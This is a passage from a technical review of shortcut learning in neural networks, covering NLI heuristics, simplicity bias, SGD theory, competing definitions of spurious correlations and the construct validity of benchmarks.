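The runs were much more alike on MNLI. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 got the same 6,526 of 9,815 pairs right. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), some runs nearly always wrongly labeled the first as implying the second, while others usually didn't.

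The researchers think that training could end at many solutions equally attractive to a "low-bias learner", so small accidents determined the outcome. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that runs that handled overlap well and runs that handled it badly lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation between runs on HANS with a larger version of BERT, and showed that the pretraining seed also affected the results.

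However, chance explains only part of this. If BERT had been equally likely to learn the overlap rule or real grammar, some runs should have scored near 100% on examples where the rule gives the wrong answer. The best run got 55%, about the same as guessing, and every run failed on passives. All the runs were biased toward the overlap rule, though to different degrees.

The training data also contributed. The overlap rule is right on 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to. That resembles the waste case, but the exceptions are so rare in the whole training set that ignoring them barely hurts performance, so in practice this is close to a tie. McCoy and colleagues accordingly suggest using models with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentences. They also point out that different children hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars, which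 suggests that a learner with the right biases could manage with imperfect data.

### Cues that are easy to extract

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often, then made the shortcut more available by scaling it up.

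Because the two cues were correlated, even the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would. This measure is fair to the learner because it excludes reliance that the data justify.

When the cues were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input, they still relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. The bias was small in networks with only linear units but appeared with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

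The researchers also derived a rule for a simplified two-layer ReLU network. The network relies more on whichever cue has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's availability and $\mu$ measures how far apart the cue puts the two classes, relative to the noise. For a cue that is right 90% of the time, $\mu$ is 1.28, and for one that is right 85% of the time, it is 1.04. The network should therefore rely more on the less predictive cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

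A cue's size in an image can also make it more available. When a circle and a square in the same picture both indicated the class, an image classifier relied too much on the circle if it was larger, even if it was less predictive. This could explain why image classifiers so often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does. When a network was trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the background influenced it far more than it would have influenced an ideal classifier, even though the bird itself was 99% predictive. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds on misleading backgrounds.

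A cue may also be easy to use because it allows a simple rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a rule's simplicity by how few straight pieces its decision boundary needs. One piece is enough if all positive examples have high values of some input and all negative examples have low values, but four are needed if the two classes alternate in five bands of values.

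They trained networks on data with one input of the simple kind and many of the banded kind, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks always relied on the simple input. Shuffling it across examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded inputs had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

The result was the same with pictures that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit. They were capable of using the vehicle, since one of them scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

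These datasets are quite artificial, which Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They rigorously define and prove simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. Still, it is hard to attribute the choice of cue to the data when a network leaves 249 perfect cues unused, since the data would have supported any of them just as well if a designer had intended it.

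### Shortcuts that cost accuracy

Shah and colleagues also built a case in which relying on the simple input lowers accuracy. They added noise to that input so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the other inputs, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. The networks reached only 94–95% accuracy on a same-distribution test, and shuffling the simple input again reduced their accuracy to chance. An extensive search over training settings did not fix this. But when the researchers removed the simple input, the same networks learned the banded ones and scored 100%.

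The extra information therefore made the networks less accurate. The natural explanation is that the learner prefers simple rules. The data and the objective cannot easily explain the result, because the data contained a perfect rule, the objective rewarded it, and the networks could learn it.

The networks also got 98–99.9% of their training examples right, which is more than the simple input allows, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies how a shortcut and memorisation can work together. It focuses on what it calls perception tasks, in which something visible in the input fully determines the label, such as sorting celebrity photos by hair colour.

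Their mathematical example has the same percentages as the waste case. One input equals the label, another equals 10 times the shortcut, and 298 more are pure noise. A linear model trained in the standard way on 1,000 examples fitted all of them, but got less than 40% right on a shifted test where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Its accuracy was about 90% on new examples that followed the shortcut and about 30% on exceptions. This works out at roughly 84% on a test with the same distribution as the training data, where using only the input that equals the label would have given 100%.

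Their explanation starts from the margin, which is the label times the model's output. A positive margin means a correct answer. When a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, standard training gradually moves it towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The smallest weights do not always belong to the core cue, as a rough calculation shows:

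- **Core cue alone:** a weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1. The squared size of the weights is 1.
- **Shortcut plus memorising:** a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut is enough for the examples that follow it, because that input is ten times as large. This adds only 0.01 to the squared size. The exceptions now have a margin of −1, so the model has to gain 2 on each from its particular pattern of noise. If there are 10 exceptions, that adds about $4 \times 10/298 \approx 0.13$.

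The second solution has a squared size of about 0.14, so standard training favours it, even though it fails on new exceptions because their noise is different. Puli and colleagues prove that models of this kind rely more on the shortcut than on the core cue if exceptions are rare enough and the shortcut input is large enough. The proof also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, although such models are usually thought to be less prone to this problem.

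With about 100 exceptions, as in the experiment, the same rough calculation gives a squared size of 1.35, more than the core cue needs, so the preference for small weights may not fully explain the result. Gradient descent also changes the weight on a large input faster, which gives the shortcut an early advantage.

This may seem to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found little bias in linear models. The results probably differ because the two classes in their data overlapped, so no linear model could fit every example and there was a single best one. Scaling up a cue then just makes its weight smaller. In the example by Puli and colleagues, many linear models fit every training example, and the scale of the inputs affects which one training finds.

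Puli and colleagues also prove that a linear model trained on more examples than it has input features must use only the core cue if its margin is the same on every example. This is about the strongest argument for blaming the learner, because different training could have found the right rule from the same data without anyone identifying the shortcut.

### How the shortcut wins during training

Recent theory describes how a network can learn a shortcut in place of a better rule. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a small ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch of examples. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. The third input is a shortcut that nearly always equals the label, and the rest are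 noise.

Neither of the first two inputs predicts the label by itself, so at the start the network gets very little signal to combine them. The third input does predict the label by itself, and the weights on it grow exponentially. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, and those examples then have almost no effect on the weights. If examples where the third input gives the wrong label are very rare, they have too little effect to compensate, and the weights that compute the XOR of the first two inputs almost stop growing.

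LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs increases, a network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with enough training for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with enough exceptions, parts of the network did switch to XOR later on, while other parts kept the shortcut. For an idealised network with one hidden unit, the researchers estimate how long it takes for the weight on XOR to overtake the weight on the shortcut:

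$$\tau \approx \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions and $w_0$ is the starting weight on XOR. With $w_0 = 0.01$, this takes almost five times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1%. So whether a network ends up with the shortcut can depend on when its developers stop training, as well as on the data.

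*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) is more optimistic about SGD. It treats each training example as a player that can push the network towards either the core cue or the shortcut. In its analysis, updating on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut in the long run, while updating on small random batches favours the core cue. In an experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour before the digit, and smaller batches reduced its bias towards colour.

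In both papers, the network learns the shortcut first. The papers differ on what happens next, perhaps partly because LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires large batches, which behave more like the whole dataset. Li and colleagues also assume that the network already has separate parts for the two cues early in training, so their result cannot explain how the part for the core cue develops. In the XOR model, the shortcut blocks this development.

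Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tried to locate shortcuts within image networks. They trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean pictures and the other on pictures with an added shortcut, such as a small digit in the corner that usually matched the class. The two networks shared some blocks of layers, which let them estimate how much each block contributed to the extra errors on clean pictures.

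No single block accounted for the shortcut. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing information about the core cue. This fits the idea that a shortcut displaces the core cue rather than just outweighing it, although the pattern varied a lot between datasets and architectures.

### Can a preference be wrong?

Many rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree about new inputs, so a learner has to prefer some rules to others to make predictions at all. When two cues fit the training data equally well, a learner without any preference could only guess on inputs where the cues disagree. Calling its preference wrong assumes that somebody has decided which cue is the core one.

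As with the stars and moons, whether the networks failed depends on the task. If the task were to read the digit above the car or truck, the networks that ignored the vehicles would have behaved perfectly.

The preference for simple rules also has benefits. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often present it as a strength, a form of Occam's razor that helps networks generalise. Suppose a learner has ten examples with 100 random inputs each. There are 4,950 pairs of inputs, and about five of them would match all ten labels under the XOR rule by chance. There is only about a 10% chance that even one of the 100 inputs would match all the labels on its own. A learner that tries single inputs first will therefore learn fewer coincidental rules, but it will also learn the shortcut in the XOR model.

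Several critics of the learner implicitly accept this point. McCoy and colleagues want learners with stronger biases, and which biases are right depends on the grammar the model is supposed to learn. Puli and colleagues call the preference for small weights "unsuitable for perception tasks", which is a judgment about a kind of task. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers have to add criteria from the application for choosing among equally accurate models. On this view, underspecification is a gap in what the developers asked for, which the learner has to fill.

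The reply seems correct for ties but much weaker for waste, because we can see that the learner has done badly without knowing what anyone intended. For example, Shah and colleagues' networks improved from 95% to 100% on the task as the labels defined it after losing an input.

One can defend the simplicity bias as a general default, because every preference does badly on some dataset and a preference for seven alternating bands would be useless almost everywhere else. The bias still does harm when it lowers accuracy, though how often that happens in practice is an open question. The waste case requires a core cue that nearly always determines the label. Hair colour and the body of a bird probably come close to this in photographs. Sentence meaning determines the label less often in NLI, where careful readers disagree about many of the labels.

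## Which correlations count as spurious

Whether a learner has picked the wrong cue usually depends on which cues count as spurious, and that is often a matter of judgement. Several researchers have proposed formal definitions, but they disagree even about simple cases, such as whether the word "amazing" is a legitimate sign of a positive review.

### No single word may predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They hold that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call such a task a competency problem, which means that knowing one feature of the input should leave all labels equally likely. With two labels:

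$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

The word "amazing" appears more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. But it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent speaker wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues think the correlation gives more information about word frequency in reviews than about a machine's ability to understand them. They accept that using the correlation makes sense if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately.

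Real datasets rarely meet this standard, and the researchers offer a simple model of why. Suppose someone draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative example, the person throws that example away with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the remaining examples that contain "amazing", the share of positive ones is:

$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For example, if 200 draws contain "amazing" and half of them are positive, then with $r = 0.5$ the person discards 50 of the 100 negative ones, leaving 100 positive draws out of 150, or two thirds. The replacement draws come from the same source and go through the same filter, so they don't change the proportion. With $r = 0.9$, the positive share is 91%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the outcome of annotators' habits, not that annotators actually work like this.

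Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias. The expected share stays at $1/(2-r)$ while the chance variation around it shrinks, so a statistical test can detect smaller and smaller biases. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, and with so many tests they needed a strict threshold of about five standard errors to avoid false alarms. With two labels and $n$ occurrences of a word, that threshold is $0.5 + 5/(2\sqrt{n})$:

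| Occurrences of the word | Weakest association the test detects | Rejection rate $r$ that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.25% | 1% |

SNLI has three labels, so its thresholds differ, but the pattern is the same. When the researchers kept a random 24% of the training set, far fewer words exceeded the threshold.

A larger dataset is therefore not more biased, and an "artifact" in this sense can be a very weak association. It could still matter, because a model can combine many weak cues. To test whether models learn these cues, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI (ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT). Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with words that had a weak link. This shows that the model learned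 the associations, but not much about whether they override context, because a single-word input has no context and the label that appears more often with that word is a sensible guess.

The definition also counts as spurious some cues that its own proponents accept. In a second dataset, the task is to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. Examples that combine "have" and "of" almost always have the same answer, because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in modern English. Gardner and colleagues say that such cases are not artifacts. They are surely right, but they know this from English grammar and not from the statistical test, which flags this combination like any other.

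### Pizza and sushi

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) examines the definition using a small invented language. Every sentence is a three-part review of a food, such as "the pizza / was / delicious". The sentiment label depends only on the last two parts, but the reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, to a degree set by a number $\alpha$. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the other two combinations each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$.

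With $\alpha = 0.6$, 40% of all sentences praise pizza and 10% criticise it, so 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" therefore predicts sentiment without affecting it, since replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence would leave the sentiment unchanged.

A word can also affect a label that it does not predict. Here are four possible endings of a sentence and how common they are in two versions of the language:

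| Ending | Sentiment | Balanced version | Version with little negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | 25% | 45% |
| wasn't disappointing | positive | 25% | 5% |
| was disappointing | negative | 25% | 45% |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 25% | 5% |

In the balanced version, "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences. Neither word predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it. In the other version, "delicious" goes with a positive label 90% of the time because people seldom negate. That correlation is spurious by Gardner and colleagues' standard, although Eisenstein points out that no reasonable definition of bias would cover it. The standard requires every part of the grammar to be exactly balanced, so a realistic language would almost never meet it.

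The correlations also differ in how likely they are to last. Other reviewers might well prefer sushi, but it is hard to imagine any using "delicious" as an insult. Eisenstein therefore recommends concentrating on words that predict the label but could be changed without changing the label. Identifying those words requires knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires such knowledge.

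This objection is convincing against the claim that all single-word correlations are spurious, but weaker against using balance to design a test. A model that reads only one word of each ending scores 50% on the balanced version, so a higher score requires combining words. Eisenstein's own criterion also has a gap. It treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike because both affect the sentiment, yet negation words were among the cues in SNLI and MNLI that first made researchers worry about artifacts. Eisenstein acknowledges that singling out negation would need further justification.

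### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question whether balance achieves what Gardner and colleagues want. In their example, which resembles the balanced language above, the training set is "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get every example right by memorising the four word pairs. It will then probably call "not very good" positive, because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and it can only guess when "good" appears alone.

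One could go on to balance pairs of words, but then some tasks become impossible to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with the XOR rule:

| Inputs | Label in the original data | Label in the examples added for balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original data already satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition, since each input is 1 equally often under both labels. After the additions, every pair of input values has one example with each label, so the inputs no longer predict the label. The same would happen with text if one balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest document, because each complete document would then appear equally often with every label.

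Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones. Gardner and colleagues never proposed balancing all combinations, and they expect the real information to lie in complex ones. They admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, so the definition depends on where someone draws the line between simple and complex features.

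The same difficulty arises in real data. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reweighted training examples so that thousands of individual words became less informative about the label. On SNLI and two other datasets, this weakened the correlations between single words and labels but strengthened those between word pairs and labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were only somewhat less biased towards the labels associated with individual words in the original data.

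Serrano and colleagues conclude that bias in language models is not purely a data problem. Their experiment may not test this well, because reweighting examples doesn't add variety. In SNLI's training set, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. If "nobody" were the only word to balance, each of those 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction, and a model could memorise them. The researchers mention the lack of variety as a possible cause of the bias.

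Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that removing these correlations would be undesirable even if it were possible. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions. In 2022, a sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. The answer changes to Donald Trump if the context is the year 2019, and to Josiah Bartlet if it is the first season of *The West Wing*. A model trained on data in which no answer was more common than another would have no default. It would also lack common-sense assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

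A default can be wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which leaves unclear whether the writer liked the movie. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of words such as "great". Schwartz and Stanovsky would like models to abstain or ask for more information in such cases. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, where they think people have good reason to keep a model from having any default.

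A good default and a shortcut can look the same statistically, because both are correlations that usually hold but sometimes don't. The difference seems to be whether the model changes its prediction when the context contradicts it, and one can't tell that from how often a word and a label occur together.

### What would happen if the text were different

Causal definitions concern what would happen after a change to the input, as in Eisenstein's argument. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from an informal idea: a spurious correlation is a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. The analyst names that factor, $Z$, which might be the genre of a film when the task is to predict a critic's rating from a review. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

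$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'$$

Here $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same.

Nobody can observe both versions of a naturally written text, so Veitch and colleagues work out what traces an invariant model would leave in ordinary data. These depend on how the data came about:

- **The label influences the text**, as when a critic's opinion shapes the review. The model's predictions should then be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same true label.
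- **The text influences the label**, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. If $Z$ and the label also share a common cause, the predictions should be independent of $Z$ overall.

Applying the wrong independence condition can penalise a perfect model. In MNLI, where $Z$ is the presence of a negation word, pairs with a negation word are contradictions unusually often. A model that got every label right would predict "contradiction" more often for these pairs, so its predictions would depend on $Z$ overall. They would be independent of $Z$ among pairs with the same true label, because the model would always predict that label.

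The condition for labels that influence the text applies to MNLI, because the annotators received a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it. When Veitch and colleagues penalised BERT for violating this condition, its accuracy improved a lot on the combination of label and negation where it had been worst, though its overall accuracy fell slightly. Penalising it for violating the other condition brought no improvement. On a set of product reviews, the wrong penalty even made the model more sensitive to the factor it was supposed to ignore. Two developers with identical data might therefore need different training objectives, depending on how people produced the data.

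A causal diagram alone does not determine which correlations are spurious. Suppose the task is to predict helpfulness votes and $Z$ is the reviewer's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful, so sentiment affects votes through the text. Book reviews may also be both more positive and more popular with voters, which links sentiment to votes even if neither affects the other. Veitch and colleagues call an association "purely spurious" if, given $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. In other cases, they leave each analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for the application. A model that is fully invariant to sentiment would also have to ignore any detail that came from enthusiasm, even if detail makes reviews more helpful everywhere.

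It is also hard to verify that a model is invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that passing the independence tests puts no limit on how often a change in $Z$ would change the prediction. Suppose a classifier calls half of all comedies and half of all romances good. Genre might have no effect on its predictions, or changing the genre might reverse every prediction, with equal numbers switching in each direction. The observed shares would be the same in both cases. Veitch and colleagues had already said that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, though in their experiments enforcing the right condition did make models less sensitive to edited texts. Testing the model on edited texts is a better check when someone can make the edits directly.

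Another result from Fawkes and Evans is more troubling for the definition itself. If $Z$ influences every variable the model can see, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictor gives the same answer for every input. For example, an author's mood may well affect every sentence of a review at least slightly, and strict invariance to mood would then rule out any useful prediction from the text.

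### Necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of feature that call for different treatment. The name of a director in a film review is irrelevant to the sentiment, so a model should ignore it. But the word "not" in an NLI hypothesis is necessary for determining the right label, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence.

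To make this precise, they borrow two quantities from the study of causation:

- **Probability of necessity:** among examples that have the feature and the label, how often would the label change if something else replaced the feature?
- **Probability of sufficiency:** among examples that have neither, how often would adding the feature produce the label?

Joshi and colleagues score a feature on necessity, the probability that removing it would change the label, and sufficiency, the probability that adding it would produce the label. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. A director's name in a movie review scores low on both measures. The word "not" scores high on necessity for contradictions but low on sufficiency, since adding it to a random sentence usually won't contradict the premise. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" scores high on sufficiency,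 since adding it to a negative review is quite likely to make the review positive.

Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters. The researchers trained RoBERTa only on MNLI pairs whose sentences share most of their words, with the labels balanced. The model did poorly on pairs with little overlap, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data. A comparable experiment used an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, and accuracy did not differ much between pairs with and without them. When the researchers removed information about word overlap from a model's internal representation, accuracy fell considerably on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. Removing information about the exclamation marks had little effect.

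Necessary features are also difficult to test. With a director's name, one can swap the name and see whether the prediction changes. With word overlap, one has to keep the overlap and change the label, which means changing something else in the sentences, so the result depends on what changed. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, BERT got 12.9% right in HANS and 82.5% in MNLI, while a large version of RoBERTa got 56.2% and 93.6%. The HANS pairs require knowledge of grammar, such as passives, that MNLI rarely requires, and some of the MNLI pairs may contain other clues to the label, such as negation. The low HANS scores therefore do not measure only how much a model relies on overlap.

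This definition may be too broad. Joshi and colleagues concede that context can change the effect of practically any feature in language, which would make every feature spurious to some extent, much as Gardner and colleagues hold. Joshi and colleagues propose accepting features whose spuriousness is low, but that requires a cutoff. Estimating the probabilities also requires people to label altered sentences.

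### Training and deployment

Other definitions compare the data a model is trained on with the data it is later used on, without considering causes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence that is present during development but not in deployment. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog breeds against various backgrounds, is stricter in one of its two settings, where the correlation between a breed and a background must be positive in training and negative in the test.

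These definitions are easy to check once both sets of data exist. They also imply, oddly, that a cue can become spurious without any change in the model or the training data. If people only used a classifier on new SNLI pairs, "nobody" would be a good sign of a contradiction.

Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the range of changes one expects, which somebody has to specify before deployment. For example, a correlation in street photographs may survive a move to another city but not to another continent. Bell and Wang point out that if one allows all possible changes, every correlation is spurious, because each one fails in some distribution.

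Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a more careful version. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part, which must meet two conditions:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

In words, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part doesn't, but only during training. This definition fits cases of conflict, where ignoring the shortcut lowers accuracy. It does not fit the stars and moons, because shape already determines the label in every training picture. Location adds no information, so it does not count as spurious. The definition also excludes cases of waste, where the core feature is always right but the learner follows a less accurate cue. It is therefore too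 narrow for deciding whether the model or the task definition is at fault.

A definition can also be too broad. In their game-theoretic study of training, Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that separates the examples exactly as the true labels do. One feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model relies on it more when making mistakes. They prove that whenever a core feature exists and a model is neither always right nor always wrong, some shortcut exists too. By this definition, nearly every imperfect model has learned a shortcut, whatever the reason for its mistakes. The definition also requires a true label for every input, and NLI pairs on which careful readers disagree have none.

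Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) calls a correlation spurious if some factor is informative about both the text and the label in training, but its link to the label is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. Suppose a classifier learns to diagnose a disease from the notes of several hospitals. If one hospital sees more cases and starts its notes with a standard paragraph, that paragraph predicts the disease in training but would be useless at a new hospital. By contrast, the word "boring" may be a worse sign in a book review than in a review of a kitchen appliance. That correlation also varies between settings, but Feder and colleagues don't call it spurious because the word directly affects the label.

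### What has to come from outside the data

The definitions give different verdicts on three of the words discussed above, and each needs information that is not in the training examples:

| A correlation is spurious if... | "Pizza" | "Delicious" | "Nobody" in SNLI | Needed from outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single word predicts the label | yes | yes | yes | that the task is to understand language, and which features are simple |
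| the word predicts the label but changing it would not change the label | yes | no | no | a causal account of the task |
| adding the word would not reliably produce the label | yes | partly | largely | people's labels for altered sentences, and a cutoff |
| it holds in training but not in deployment | if tastes differ | if negation or sarcasm is common | if other people write the sentences | a forecast of where people will use the model |

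The second row's verdict on "nobody", a standard example of an artifact, reflects the fact that changing the word to "somebody" often changes whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise. The word predicts contradiction suspiciously strongly, but one can call the correlation too strong only by comparing the dataset with another collection of sentences that one considers more natural.

Even routine statistical tests need such information. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which looks for spurious correlations in the memories of AI agents, counts a correlation as spurious if it disappears when a third factor is held constant. Someone has to suggest that factor before the test can be run.

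Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, had to separate spurious cues from signs of quality in a large collection of human judgements about texts. They argue that spuriousness is not a purely statistical property and that even a complete causal diagram would not settle which cues are spurious, because someone still has to decide which paths in the diagram are legitimate. That decision depends on what the measurement is supposed to capture. With the helpfulness votes, for example, two people could agree that enthusiasm affects length and length affects votes, yet disagree about whether a model should use that path.

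It is hard to fault a model for lacking information that nobody gave it. But sometimes the developers do have that information, and Tanaka and colleagues study a case in which it is exact. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of candidate solutions from best to worst, not the size of the differences between their scores. Changing the scores while keeping their order therefore has no effect on how the algorithms behave. Any model whose predictions get worse after such a change must have used something irrelevant.

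A model using a standard set of features explained 85% of the variation in the results on ordinary test problems, but only 23% after the stretching. With features based only on the ranking of the solutions, it explained 66% both times. The developers could have ruled out the shortcut in advance because they knew how the algorithms work. But if they had chosen features by the ordinary test score, they would have picked the ones that allowed the shortcut.

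## Whether a benchmark measures a capability or defines it

Tanaka and colleagues could rule out a cue with certainty because they knew exactly how their search algorithms worked. Nobody has such exact knowledge of "language understanding", "reasoning" or "object recognition". One could argue that these terms have no precise meaning until a test defines them. If so, many shortcuts are not failures, because a system that passes the test has met the only standard there was, and anyone who objects to how it passed is changing the task.

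### The test as the definition

This argument is a form of operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a scientific concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. Length measured with a rod and length measured with light are then, strictly speaking, two concepts, even if the numbers agree wherever both methods work. The psychologist Edwin Boring had made a similar claim in 1923, writing that intelligence is what the tests test.

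The view that a benchmark defines a capability appeals to people who build AI systems because anyone can check a score, whereas a dispute over whether a model "really" understands may never be settled. It also gives developers an answer to critics who dismiss every success as a trick. If a benchmark consists only of a dataset, a metric and the word "reasoning", it is hard to say by what standard a system with a perfect score has failed.

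But if "language understanding" just means a high score on one dataset, as operationalism implies, then one can't infer anything from the score about texts outside that dataset. People who cite a score as a sign of progress nearly always mean that the ability will carry over to other cases. They are therefore using the test as evidence of the ability, and can't also treat it as the definition. A strict operationalist would even have to say that SNLI and MNLI define two different kinds of inference.

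### Construct validity

The classic answer comes from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Psychologists had tests for traits such as anxiety, but they would not have accepted any single behaviour as the definition of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl called such a trait a construct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a construct as an unobservable attribute that a test is meant to measure, and applies the idea to AI capabilities.

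For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other traits and behavior. Anxious people, for example, might avoid risks or do worse under pressure. An anxiety test is one fallible indicator among several. If people with high scores don't behave as the theory predicts, either the test or the theory is wrong, and researchers have to find out which. The word "anxiety" therefore has some meaning apart from the test, although nobody ever defines it completely. On this view, a system can pass a test of understanding and still lack understanding.

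*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* uses mathematical reasoning as an example. If several benchmarks measure it, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities (discriminant validity).

Benchmarks can also agree because they share a shortcut. Suppose a model's score depends on the ability in question, $a$, on its knack for whatever the testing method happens to reward, $m$, and on noise, $e$:

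$$s = 0.5\,a + 0.7\,m + e$$

The knack might be for annotators' habits or for multiple-choice options. Suppose also that $a$ and $m$ vary independently between models, each with a variance of 1, and that the noise brings the variance of the score to 1. Two benchmarks of this kind would correlate as follows:

| What the two benchmarks share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ability and method | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 |
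| Ability only | 0.25 |
| Method only | 0.49 |

Two thirds of the 0.74 correlation comes from the method, so the figure overstates convergent validity. The problem is visible in the other rows, where two tests of different abilities correlate more strongly than two tests of the same ability. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended this kind of comparison in 1959. SNLI and MNLI alone don't allow it, because they share a collection method and some artifacts.

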